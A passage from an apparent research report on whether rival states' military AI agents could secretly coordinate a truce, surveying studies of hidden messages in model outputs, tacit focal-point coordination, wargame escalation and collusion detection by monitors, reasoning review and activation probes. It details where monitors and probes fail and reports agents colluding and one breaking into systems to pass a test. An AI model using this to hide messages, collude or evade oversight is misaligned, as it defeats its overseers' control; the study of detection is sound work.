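Later evaluations tested whether a model could hide its own reasoning, which is harder because the model has to solve a problem while concealing its working. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) cites two evaluations from 2025, by Guo and colleagues and by Zolkowski and colleagues, that found models largely unable to do this. Karpov then tested 28 American and Chinese models on the easier task of hiding a sequence of numbers in the answer to an unrelated question. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model on short sequences.

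| Digits to hide | Numbers correct, on average | Whole sequence correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% |
| 8 | 78% | 54% |
| 16 | 29% | 0% |
| 26 | 19% | 0% |

Many of the other models scored close to zero at every length. The four that Karpov singles out as capable, three Claude Opus models and xAI's Grok Code Fast, were all American. The average score over all lengths rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, so the ability seems to be improving. The GPT-5 models refused more often than older GPT models, although GPT-5.2 refused and then partly complied in 6 of 644 trials.

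In 83 attempts, none of the models Karpov tested on hidden reasoning could solve a maths problem while hiding the working. A later version of *NEST*, which covered 34 models, reached the same conclusion. Models did better when they printed meaningless filler before their answer than when they tried to conceal their reasoning. But Claude Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight single-digit numbers without error.

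These results probably understate what today's systems can do, because developers have released much stronger models since and Karpov only prompted the models, without training them for the task. Even four digits would be plenty for a truce, which needs little more than a yes or a no. However, Karpov told the models which encoding to use, and nobody would do that for two rival systems.

### Agreeing on a scheme without talking

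The receiver of a hidden message has to know where to look and how to decode it. Spies who work for the same agency can agree on this in advance. Rival systems have made no such agreement, and if they discussed a scheme openly, they would reveal it.

Systems built by rivals could arrive at the same scheme for hiding messages without prior contact if the same choices stood out to both of them as focal points. Keeping the systems apart before deployment, an important safeguard, would then no longer prevent them from sharing a scheme. Investigators would also find no record of an agreement, because the systems would never have made one.

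A scheme usually involves several choices, and the systems have to match on all of them. If there are three independent choices and the systems match on each half the time, they match on all three only one time in eight. They could try again, but each failure would give someone another chance to notice. Two systems with fixed but different habits would also keep failing in the same way.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested single choices. Players picked an option from a list and scored only if their partner picked the same one. The researchers measured success with an index:

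index = k × Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here k is the number of options, n the number of players and nⱼ the number who chose option j. The sum divided by n(n − 1) is the chance that two randomly chosen players match. Multiplying by k makes random choices score about 1. With five options, a score of 2.5 means that two players match half the time.

The main test pooled American models (Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-oss) with Chinese ones (Alibaba's Qwen). The pool did about as well as people on questions from an earlier study in Amsterdam, but clearly worse on a set from Nottingham. Models from a single family coordinated better than the mixed pool. On the Nottingham questions, Llama models scored 2.50, Qwen models 2.14 and people 2.18. Giving the GPT-oss models more time to reason did not help, and sometimes made them worse.

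The models often converged without being told to. When players were told only to pick an option for themselves, people's choices on the Nottingham questions were close to random, at 1.20, while Llama scored 2.21 and Qwen 1.99. Two systems that make the same choice may therefore just have the same tendencies. Those tendencies would help them agree on a scheme, but are not evidence that they have one.

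Some of these habits were unlike people's. Offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people often chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. AI systems may therefore share focal points that a human monitor would never think of. Models also frequently chose whichever option came first, but this helps them coordinate only if both systems see the list in the same order.

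Aharon and colleagues also tried a game in which the players' interests conflicted. Two players each assigned every disc on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agreed on who should get a disc, that player received its value, and if they disagreed, both lost 20% of it. Pairs of people earned about 51 points between them, whereas a GPT-oss model matched with people's recorded choices earned about 61. Two players who claimed everything for themselves would have lost about 42. A model can therefore agree on a division without discussing it, even when its partner wants some of the same things, though these players had no orders to harm each other.

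Systems that can watch each other do not need to coordinate on the first try, because a convention can form between them. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Most models tended to follow it anyway, and small differences grew until the whole group agreed.

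Groups of Llama 3 70B could reach agreement with up to about 30 agents, and groups of GPT-4o with up to about 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do so with 1,000, the largest group tested. These are old models, and De Marzo says the results show only that "a basic ingredient is in place," not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The port has only two agents, so group size would not be an obstacle there. But each agent would have to see what the other had chosen, and military cyber agents try to hide their actions.

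### How alike are American and Chinese models?

Two systems are more likely to converge if they resemble each other, and copies of one model resemble each other most. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared 23 open-weight models, including Qwen, with people who had answered the same prompts in 13 languages. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Two answers from the same model scored 0.857 on average, and answers from two different people scored 0.657. Answers from two different models were about halfway between, at 0.750. Even models from different families were more alike than people were, and every pairing of families scored at least 0.717.

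Scores like these can overstate convergence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier study that had treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. They found that 20–32% of answers with different ideas passed that threshold because they responded to the same prompt. The earlier study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so a real effect remained. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the earlier study had no human baseline. Davey and colleagues do have one, but with only about three people per prompt, and they used only one scoring method to check the similarity between different models.

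Still, models from different developers can give very similar answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, so two answers picked at random would both have used the river about 65% of the time. However, all three companies are American, so the test did not compare models from rival countries.

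Shared mistakes are better evidence that two models are alike than shared right answers, because any two good models will get many of the same questions right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

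Among the 71 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. The best American and Chinese models might therefore share more errors with each other than with weaker models from their own companies. Kim and colleagues also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had publicly stated any direct connection between them.

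### How models come to resemble each other

Developers train on much of the same public text, and some build on the same open-weight models. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can make the two alike even when the original developer keeps its model private.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, tried to measure the effect on agents. They tested 18 models from eight developers on customer-service tasks and compared their behaviour with that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They separated the steps a task requires from optional ones. To cancel a flight, for example, every agent has to use the cancellation tool, but only some look up the booking first. The overall score in the table combines agreement on which optional tools to use with similarity in the order of steps and in how agents reuse results.

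| Model | Developer | Overall similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement on optional tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic (US) | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot (China) | 82.7% | 82.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu (China) | 80.3% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | 78.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 76.1% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba (China) | 75.9% | 68.1% |

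Pairs of models from the same family scored 5.9 percentage points higher than pairs from different families. But Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, behaved more like Claude Sonnet than Google's or OpenAI's model did, and almost as much like it as Anthropic's Opus did. A model's nationality is therefore a poor guide to which other models it resembles.

In a controlled test, Yang and colleagues found that distillation made a model score closer to its teacher and further from an unrelated model. Kimi-K2's score is therefore what one would expect if Moonshot had trained it on Claude's outputs, but it does not prove that Moonshot did. The scores also cover a fairly narrow range, and models that behave alike in customer service may not do so on a military network.

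Besides working habits, distillation can pass on traits that have nothing to do with the training data, which researchers call subliminal learning. For instance, if a teacher model that favours a certain animal writes lists of numbers, a student model trained on those lists can come to favour the same animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that passing on one trait can affect related ones.

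The strength of the effect depends on the model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a much larger effect in Qwen than in Google's Gemma, and essentially none in Ministral. The first attempts to pass traits between different models mostly failed. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a later experiment in which ordinary prose carried a trait from one model architecture to another. It also describes an experiment in which traits usually faded or held steady over repeated rounds of training.

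If an American model tended to help any AI agent it met, a Chinese developer that trained on its outputs could therefore copy that tendency without anyone seeing it in the data. This is speculative because the traits in the reproduction were preferences for particular animals, actors and politicians. A tendency to spare a rival against orders is much more complicated, and military retraining might remove it.

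### The hardest requirement for rival states

Sending a short hidden message seems to be the easiest part, at least for the best models once they have a scheme. Agreeing on a scheme is harder for unrelated models, although American and Chinese models can match on single choices, and repeated contact would give them time to develop a convention. The hardest part is probably finding out whether the other system is willing to take part.

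Similarity would help with this too, because a willing system could treat its own disposition as evidence about its counterpart's. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the two systems' willingness, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same. A system that is itself willing should then put the chance that the other is willing at:

p + ρ(1 − p)

With a starting chance of 30%, this gives 30% for unrelated systems, 65% for a correlation of 0.5, and 100% for systems certain to share the same disposition. If the agent needs to be 75% sure before it makes an offer, it will not make one at a correlation of 0.5.

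A system can use this reasoning only if it knows what kind of system it is dealing with, and armed forces have good reason to keep that secret. The American agent at the port might not know which model controls the Chinese software, let alone how the Chinese military has retrained it. The two systems could be closely related and never discover it. It would be worse for the agent to make an offer to a system that seemed familiar but was loyal to the Chinese military.

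Most military systems would also have little chance to learn more, because they would run on closed networks or see each other's words only after officials had edited and translated them. Cyber agents could contact each other directly, but one might remove the other within minutes.

The port is the exception, because the agents there share a network for three months. Each can see every day that its software has survived, so it can gradually grow more confident that the other will hold back. This kind of tacit truce does not require hidden messages. Secret messages would matter more if the agents wanted something they could not arrange just by holding back, such as hiding copies of each other from both governments. They would then have to make an explicit offer, and an agent loyal to its government could expose it.

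## How do AI models behave when they act for rival states?

In simulated crises, AI models that played the leaders of rival states mostly fought hard for their own side, even when a copy of the same model led the other. This counts against the idea that AI systems would automatically side with each other, but it is weak evidence about secret coordination, because the models were acting as the governments and had nobody to keep a secret from. But in simpler games that reward cooperation, models from different companies often cooperate without exchanging messages.

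### A simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since overtaken by stronger models, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

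On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of escalating further by accident, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

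In 95% of the games (20 of 21), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. In 76%, at least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, so the models may not have chosen all of this escalation. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

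The models also deceived each other, but each model always did so on behalf of the state it was playing. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which made it look trustworthy. At the highest levels, its actions were harsher than its signals 60% of the time. Threats rarely worked, since opponents backed off after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing badly. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9% of decisions. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions difficult for the models, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

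A simpler explanation is that the game penalized concessions. Each turn, the side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. The scenarios also discouraged restraint. According to one, allies would defect if the leader backed down, and according to another, whoever struck first would probably survive.

Payne compares the simultaneous moves to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides can gain by cooperating. But here one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, so a truce could not improve both sides' scores. Models that kept fighting under these rules might still cooperate if both sides could gain from it.

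GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and rarely used nuclear weapons, but it won six of the eight with a deadline and used nuclear weapons in all eight. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne cannot fully isolate the effect of time pressure. Still, a government that had watched its model hold back for months could badly misjudge what the model would recommend on the last day of an ultimatum.

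The game between two copies of GPT-5.2 looked the most like a truce. It lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one was slowly losing territory. The game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. But GPT-5.2 also held back against opponents that escalated. In one game, it was still only hinting at nuclear weapons after Claude had used one. GPT-5.2's restraint seems to have depended on whether it faced a deadline, not on what its rival did.

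### How much depends on the set-up

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) had already found similar tendencies in much older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of a single model ran eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested escalated to some degree, often through arms races and in rare cases with nuclear weapons. Most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict.

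This is better evidence against automatic solidarity than Payne's games. Each agent's instructions included the fact that AI systems also controlled the other nations, and the agents could send each other private messages. They still ended up in arms races with copies of themselves.

A few words of instruction can change such results considerably. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and the average score per nation was 6.37. They then asked the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, which added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The average fell by 57% to 2.76, and nuclear actions disappeared. Lowering the temperature, which controls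 how random a model's output is, reduced the score by up to 48%.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, since it tested one small model in one scenario, with ten runs per condition. But it suggests that a military could make its agents much more restrained just by changing a setting or a sentence, and that this restraint could look like a truce from outside.

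The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use than Payne did. It tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose among five options. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8–22%.

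The results differ partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged 31 decisions each. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. That is still only half of Payne's figure, and a difference between models cannot explain all of the gap, because GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. Payne's scoring rewarded aggression, and each side responded to the other's earlier escalation, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked about one decision at a time and kept no score.

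The studies also disagree about how much wording matters. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. These sentences increased the share of answers that chose nuclear threats or use by at most 8 percentage points. Changing which state the models advised had a larger effect. The share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The developer's nationality predicted these choices poorly, because Chinese companies built the two models that chose nuclear options most often and also the one that chose them least often.

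When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Because answers vary this much, two rival governments' systems could easily both recommend restraint on the same day by coincidence.

The fixed options may also have hidden some willingness to cooperate. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options and propose something else. In the arms-control scenarios, the models did so in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A truce depends on this kind of offer, but the original options only let a model cooperate or refuse.

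### Cooperation between different companies' models

Tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma test tacit coordination more directly, because both players can gain from a truce. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made almost 32,000 decisions. The tournaments used Axelrod's payoffs, and the players could not exchange messages. After each round, the match had a fixed chance δ of continuing, which has to be at least 0.5 for a truce to last.

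The table shows how often two of the models cooperated in tournaments where most of the other players were simple scripted strategies.

| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Can a truce last in theory? | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | Yes | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | Yes | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | No | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to, and the other players exploited it. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave successful players more copies in the next phase, so GPT-4o mini soon disappeared from that tournament.

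In the last tournament, models from all three companies played each other, a statistical program and a player that moved at random. Gemini cooperated 92.5% of the time, OpenAI's model 95.7% and Anthropic's 95.8%. These averages include games between copies of the same model. At the start, each model faced eight players from rival AI companies, three copies of itself and eight players that were not language models. Rates this high would still be hard to reach unless models from different companies usually cooperated with each other.

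Newer models vary much more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the most cooperative models were also quick to retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after a betrayal. A truce requires behaviour that is conditional in this way, and GPT-5.2's restraint in the nuclear crises was not.

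Most of these games had a known length of ten rounds, which in theory rules out cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless cooperated more than half the time through round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Replacing agents on a fixed schedule might therefore do little to prevent truces between such models, except perhaps just before a replacement.

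However, Affonso had only 16 of the models play each other, and most of those were cheaper ones. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only scripted opponents. The results show that these nine can keep a truce with a simple program, but not whether they would keep one with each other.

A company's earlier models are also a poor guide to how its later ones will behave. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% over several generations of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8% to 57% in Google's. But OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models compared in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026).

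Zúñiga Bolívar used a different method, which may explain some of the disagreement. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then competed in a population of 12 players. Strategies that scored well spread until one type had taken over. When the three types started in equal numbers, the cooperative type won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt style. Every contest used strategies from a single model, so these results don't show whether models from different companies would cooperate.

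These results do show how fragile cooperation can be. In GPT-5.4 Mini's most cooperative condition, the cooperative type won 70% of the time, but this fell to 42% when each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake. The prompt's wording also mattered. In populations that started with an aggressive majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over 24% of the time when the prompt used the language of game theory and 65% of the time when it described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. Military cyber agents would often misread each other's moves, and their orders would not be written in the language of game theory.

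### What these experiments leave out

Most models in the crisis simulations pursued the goals of the states they were playing, though every simulation gave them the chance to go easy on their opponents. Rivera and colleagues' agents pursued their states' goals even though they had been told that their opponents were also AI systems. Any general loyalty these models had to other AI systems must have been too weak to outweigh a simple instruction to act for a state.

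Secret coordination differs from the behaviour in these studies because it requires an agent to depart from its government's wishes. Payne's models played heads of government, so they had no superior to disobey or deceive. Payne and Alloui-Cros told each model to maximise its own score, so a model that cooperated was following its instructions. No model had an interest separate from the side it played, and none faced retraining or shutdown if it lost. Rivera and colleagues gave their models a private channel, but it hid messages only from other nations.

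These experiments could therefore hardly have produced secret coordination, and its absence from them is not evidence that models would refuse it.

### A direct test

A better experiment would give each model a reason to disobey its government. Two models from different developers, perhaps one American and one Chinese, could each control software on the same simulated network. A separate government, played by a person or a program, would order each model to remove the other's software and report back every round.

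Each agent would also have a long task of its own to finish. Removing the rival's software would free up computing time for this task, and losing its own software would cost it time. An unfinished task is a realistic motive, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems largely to pass a test. The payoffs for each round could look like this:

| What happens | Agent's progress on its own task | Government's score |
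|---|---|---|
| Both agents hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Both agents strike | 1 | 1 |
| This agent strikes alone | 5 | 2 |
| This agent holds back alone | 0 | −1 |

The agents, unlike their governments, are in a prisoner's dilemma and gain from a lasting truce. Each government does better when its agent strikes, whatever the other agent does, and both governments prefer a fight to a truce. Agents that held back to keep a truce would therefore be acting against both governments' interests.

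The researchers should not tell the agents to maximise their own progress, because agents that formed a truce would then again be following instructions. They could instead train the models beforehand to finish tasks of this kind, and include only the government's orders in the prompt. In half of the games, the agents would share a file where either could leave a message, but nobody would suggest using it. Comparing the two halves would show whether the agents need messages to form a truce.

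A control group would play against scripted rivals, as Affonso's strongest models did. One script would always strike, and another would copy the agent's last move. An agent that attacks neither is passive or bad at its job, while one that attacks only the first is capable of a truce. If it holds back more often with a real model than with the copying script, messages or some recognition of the other model may be contributing to its restraint.

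The researchers could measure how far an agent's restraint depends on its rival's:

conditional restraint = P(holds back | rival just held back) − P(holds back | rival just struck)

By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88 percentage points in Affonso's games and GPT-5 Nano scored 1. The researchers could also force one agent to strike during an apparent truce and see whether the other retaliated, much as economists forced pricing algorithms to undercut each other.

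To find out whether a truce was secret, researchers would compare each agent's reports with its actions. An agent that told its government about the truce would be disobedient but not secretive. Another version, in which both governments would benefit from the truce, would show whether agents report restraint their governments would welcome.

The experiment would need many more games than Payne's. If secret truces formed in 3% of games, a study with 21 games would miss them more than half the time. If none formed in 300 games, the researchers could be about 95% confident that the true rate under those conditions was below 1%. They would also have to vary the wording of the orders, because differences in wording have changed other results so much.

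The models might also behave well because they recognised that they were being tested, as some of the models offered secret tools may have done. The researchers could make this less likely by designing the network to look like ordinary work and not mentioning games, points or evaluation in the instructions.

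## What could a government detect by watching only its own system?

A researcher who runs both agents in an experiment can read everything they write and knows what orders each received. A government sees only its own agent's reports and logs, what the rival's agent does openly, and perhaps its own model's written reasoning and internal workings.

At the port, Washington would see an agent that has removed nothing for three months. It may be incompetent, deterred, openly cautious or keeping a truce. It may also be holding back without orders because it expects a fight to hurt its own government.

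Agents that are deterred, prudent or openly cautious would normally report the Chinese software. If the reports list none, and the network isn't actually clean, the main explanations are incompetence and collusion. These are hard to tell apart because in both cases the agent takes no action and files a false report.

### Judging by results

Competition authorities have a similar problem with cartels. A cartel screen uses prices or bids to identify markets that deserve an investigation, for example because prices barely move when costs do. In 2003 the economists Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed checking, among other things, whether a firm bids differently depending on which competitor it faces, after allowing for costs. In a competitive market, the competitor's identity alone should not affect the firm's bid.

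A government could apply the same idea to a cyber agent. Suppose inspectors later find that an agent removed 180 of 200 criminal programs on its networks but only 2 of 20 Chinese military programs. If origin made no difference, it should have removed about 17 of the 20. Chance could hardly explain the gap, but the Chinese programs may be better hidden. The screen also needs somebody else to find what the agent missed, and nobody has measured its error rate for cyber agents.

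A regret-based audit measures an agent's regret, which is the difference between the best result it could have got, with everyone else's actions held fixed, and the result it did get. With Axelrod's payoffs, an agent in a truce gets 3 points in a round when striking would have brought 5, so its regret is 2. A deterred agent that holds back for its government's sake has the same regret. If the auditor also counts the retaliation that a strike would provoke, the regret disappears for both agents, so neither version of the audit can distinguish deterrence from a truce.

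Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, used regret to audit teams of AI agents that were supposed to cooperate on hospital transfers, software tasks or meeting schedules. They gave two members of a team a private channel without suggesting any misuse of it, and measured whether the pair gained at the others' expense:

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

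The researchers compared this with the same team using only a public channel. A separate language model also rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, but the collusion rating rose by a point or more in only 2. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, and the rating rose by a point or more in 15.

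The contrast suggests that actions can reveal collusion that messages do not. But the 11 models include any with an increase above zero, and random variation alone would push about half the models above zero. Nineteen coin tosses produce at least 11 heads about a third of the time, so the count by itself is weak evidence of unprompted collusion.

The method would also be harder to use on rival states' agents. Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents to suspect and used the explicit goal that all the agents shared as the baseline. The US government would have to work out what a competent and loyal agent would have achieved at the port, and it could not calculate the Chinese agent's regret without knowing what the Chinese government wanted.

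### Reading the messages

A message monitor reads the text that agents exchange and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested such monitors on simulated committees of three to eight agents, in which some members had secret instructions to steer the group towards the worse of two options. At a 1% false-positive rate, one small language model caught 10% of the attempts before the vote and another caught 25%.

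Better reading would have helped only to a limited extent, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. A program that tracked every member's public position through every round caught just 5%. After the vote, flagging any vote for the worse option identified successful collusion almost perfectly, so a test that includes the outcome can greatly overstate how well a monitor would detect collusion in time to prevent it.

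Briefing a monitor on what to look for improves detection. In one of Kaushik and colleagues' settings, a monitor with a generic prompt caught 30.5% of successful first contacts between willing agents, at a 5% false-positive rate. With a briefing drawn from other trials, it caught 53.7%.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* includes a harder case, in which two blackjack players used a code in ordinary table talk to coordinate their bets. The monitors judged 20 games with the code and 20 without it.

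| Monitor | Preparation | Coded games caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of a different kind of collusion | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of this kind of collusion | 20 | 0 |

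Claude's perfect result depended on examples of almost exactly the behaviour it had to find. Nobody has a record of a truce between American and Chinese agents, so a government's situation would be closer to the one in the row above, where Claude caught 11 of 20. If the port agents never exchange a message, the monitor has only the daily reports.

### Reading the reasoning

A model's chain of thought can openly reveal a plan, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags signs of a plan could in principle catch a truce that involves no messages, if the agent writes down why it is holding back.

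Agents do not always write down their reasons. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* reports a rerun of an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which two agents approve or reject each other's work without enough information to check it. By the experiment's definition, at least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 found an admission in the agents' written justifications and reflections in only two of those 229 rounds. These texts are not quite the same as private reasoning, but as with the port, the researchers could not tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

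If a developer penalises a model during training for writing about misconduct in its reasoning, the model may learn to continue the misconduct without writing about it. Baker and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile for this reason. A government that wants to rely on a model's reasoning therefore has to avoid training the model to suppress what that reasoning reveals.

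Even an agent's candid reasoning can be ambiguous. "If I delete this, they will delete ours" could come from a deterred agent or from one in a truce. Planning how to keep the Chinese software out of the evening report would be stronger evidence of a truce, because a loyal agent has no reason to do that.

### Looking inside the model

A probe examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes, rather than its text. Researchers collect activations from known colluders and known honest agents, then train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then scores each new message. Probing requires access to the model's internals, so a government that rents a closed commercial model would need the developer's help.

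*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduces NARCBench, a benchmark that trains probes on 50 committee scenarios in which two of four agents are instructed to collude, then tests the probes on other tasks. One measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

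On the blackjack games, the best method reached 0.99 to 1.00 on all four open-weight models tested. This is impressive because the probes had not been trained on blackjack and most of the message monitors had done badly. Results were worse on six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code and framing news stories. On Llama-3.1-70B, the only model for which the researchers report this figure, the best method caught only 38% of collusion at a 1% false-positive rate. On Shi and colleagues' task, where nobody had told the agents to collude, three of the five methods did no better than chance and the best had an AUROC of 0.73.

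Mohsin and Rahman suspected that collusion probes such as NARCBench's detect the instruction to collude rather than the agent's decision to follow it. In earlier tests, every colluder had received that instruction and no honest agent had. They therefore added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The NARCBench probe did not distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46), and it detected 7% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

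A new probe trained with the refusers as innocent examples caught 86% of the colluders. But when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, the probe's AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

One experiment got closer to the decision itself by giving every agent the same invitation and letting it choose whether to accept. A probe trained on those choices still had an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 45% of attempts when used as a monitor. Its worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly in private.

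Neither government would have told its agent to form a truce, so a probe that responds to instructions might miss one. Such a probe could still help against espionage, for instance if Chinese operators had planted orders in something the American agent read. For a truce that grew out of training, the closest test is one in which Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents and gave them no instruction. With its threshold unchanged, the decision probe raised no false alarms but flagged only 14% of the groups that contained these agents. The instruction probe flagged all of those groups, along with 21–28% of the innocent ones.

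Washington also could not use several of the NARCBench scores, because they compare agents with each other and it would not have the Chinese agent's activations. It would have to judge its own agent's score alone. These studies also used open-weight models much weaker than today's best, and nobody has shown how well the probes would work on a frontier model trained for military use.

### Testing what a message does

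Another approach measures how a message affects the agent that receives it, whether or not the message looks suspicious. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, assumes that a code in the wording of a message should affect only a partner who knows the code. Rewording the message without changing its meaning should therefore change the partner's behaviour but not an outsider's.

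The test works on stored records. An auditor takes the exact text that the receiving agent saw, replaces the message with a paraphrase and runs the model again several times. The auditor then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model without the agent's private instructions or memory. For each of them, the auditor measures how far the mix of actions shifts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts:

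gap = shift in the partner's actions − shift in the outsider's actions

Suppose the partner keeps its price steady 80% of the time after the original message and 20% of the time after the paraphrase, while the outsider keeps its own price steady 50% of the time after either. The partner's shift is 0.6 and the outsider's is 0, so the gap is 0.6.

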